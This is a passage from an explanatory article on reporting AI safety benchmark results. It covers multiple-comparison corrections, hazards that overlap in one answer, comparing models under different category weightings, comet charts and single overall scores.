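With very small categories, that correction can make it impossible to detect any difference between models. Suppose model A fails on all ten prompts in a category and model B fails on none. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%. The corrected threshold for 44 categories is 0.11%, so even this result would not be statistically significant. An evaluator who wants to compare models on each hazard needs more prompts or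 fewer categories.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an evaluator reports. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* uses it to test whether a model's rank changes with how the researchers sample questions. On English questions, 53.3% of the comparisons remained significant after the correction. However, the researchers drew 100 samples with each method, enough that even a small shift in rank can be significant. A report should therefore give the size of each difference as well as the test result.

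### Violations that belong to more than one hazard

A category table like AILuminate's counts each violation under the prompt's hazard, even if the answer contains a different one. An answer can also contain several hazards. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an answer that endorses violence against people of a certain race, which belongs under both hate and violent crimes.

The table is therefore a more reliable guide to which kinds of request lead to harm than to which kinds of harm the model produces. A parent worried about self-harm might want to know about every answer that encourages it, including answers to requests for diet advice.

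Filing violations under the hazard found in the answer would also count an answer with two hazards twice, so the categories would add up to more than the total. The denominator for each rate would be unclear, since any prompt could in principle lead to any hazard. Grouping by the answer also brings back the risk of a false Simpson's paradox. An evaluator can avoid these problems by calculating rates from the prompt labels and publishing a second table that counts the hazards found in the answers.

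### Comparing models without choosing one set of weights

Reporting results by hazard category can show where each of two models does better. If one model is at least as good in every category, its overall score will be at least as good under any weights, provided the same weights are used for both. Readers then don't need to agree on the weights to compare the two.

OpenAI makes nearly this claim when it writes that GPT-6 Astra performed "on par with or better than" the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. Astra scored lower on hate in requests that combine text and images, but OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. Because of that one result, OpenAI's claim would fail a strict check of the measured rates.

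A check that requires a model to be safer in every category will often fail by chance. If a model really is safer in all 12 categories, and each category independently has a 90% chance of showing this, the probability that all 12 do is only 28%. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, especially in a category with few prompts.

An evaluator can instead test whether a model is worse by more than a stated margin, such as two percentage points, in any category. To claim that the model is not worse by more than the margin in any category, the evaluator needs a convincing result in each one. This claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it fails if any one test fails. A large margin makes the claim easy to support but less informative, so the evaluator should fix the margin in advance.

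When each model is better somewhere, the evaluator can report the share of plausible weightings under which one of them wins. In the original results for fraud, self-harm and weapons, model A has the lower rate for fraud and model B for the other two. The answer depends heavily on which weightings count as plausible:

| Weightings considered | Share in which model A wins |
|---|---|
| All possible weightings | 10% |
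| At least 10% on every hazard | 3% |
| No more than 50% on any hazard | 0% |
| At least 50% on fraud | 41% |

These shares count all weightings in each set equally. They are not probabilities that model A is safer. An evaluator who publishes a share must also describe its set. A bank that is mainly concerned about fraud would look at the last row, while most other buyers would probably choose model B.

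The same summary is useful for comparing GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 in SSP-Bench. GPT-4o is 1.1 points behind on the pooled rate, but it is better in six of the nine categories, and about 68% of all possible weightings put it ahead. A buyer can learn more from knowing that the other three categories are violence, privacy and illegal activity than from the pooled gap.

With many categories, most random weightings tend to produce the same winner as the equal-category average, because they rarely concentrate on a few categories. With 12 categories, the standard deviation of the overall gap across weightings is 0.28 times that of the category gaps. Publishing the break-even weight, at which the winner changes, is therefore also useful. If the weights are equal within each group of categories, GPT-4o wins when the six categories it leads have more than about 59% of the total weight.

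### Showing size and rate in one chart

A bar chart of category rates leaves out the size of each category, so it can't explain a change in the overall rate that comes from a change in the mix of categories. Armstrong and Wattenberg designed the comet chart to show both rate and size. Each category is a tapered line, with size on the horizontal axis and rate on the vertical axis. The thin tail marks the category's position in the first set of results, and the thick head marks its position in the second. A black comet shows the total. In one colour scheme, blue marks categories that have grown, orange those that have shrunk, and grey those that have stayed the same size.

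The chart shows Simpson's paradox. In the earlier example with advice and weapons prompts, model A was safer in both categories but had the higher pooled rate. From A to B, the advice comet runs far to the left, because advice falls from 90% of the prompts to 10%, and the weapons comet runs far to the right. Both rise slightly, but the black comet, which shows the pooled rate, drops from 18.1% to 4.8%.

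If two models answer the same prompts and the evaluator scores every answer, all the comets are vertical and the chart shows little that a table wouldn't. The chart is more useful for comparing two versions of a benchmark or two months of live traffic. Armstrong and Wattenberg developed it with financial analysts at a large company, who also asked for a table of exact values beside it. In a later survey, nine of 11 respondents said the tool worked very or extremely well, but they were colleagues who had chosen to use it. The chart doesn't show uncertainty, so a category with ten prompts can have a long comet by chance.

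### The demand for a single figure

The main objection to reporting results by hazard category is that a purchasing officer or a regulator needs one answer, which is why Ghosh and colleagues gave AILuminate an overall grade. Without an official total, readers may also work out their own from whichever categories catch their attention.

A developer can meet this need by publishing a total with its weights and the category table. The purchasing officer can use the total, and a specialist can check whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

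People may quote the total without the table, and many visitors to the AILuminate results page from MLCommons will presumably never open the detailed reports. Including the weights in the name of the figure, as in "6.5%, three hazards weighted equally", would help because people are more likely to copy the name with the number than a footnote. A warning beside the total, such as "worst hazard: self-harm, 10%", would take up little more space.

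A yes-or-no decision doesn't always require a weighted total either. A regulator could set a maximum violation rate for each hazard and approve only systems that stay below every limit, much as v0.5 based its overall grade on the worst hazard. This prevents a good result on fraud from making up for a bad one on weapons. The regulator must still decide how strict each limit should be, and each category needs enough prompts to test its limit. If the limit for weapons is 1%, a system must give 299 answers without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it complies.
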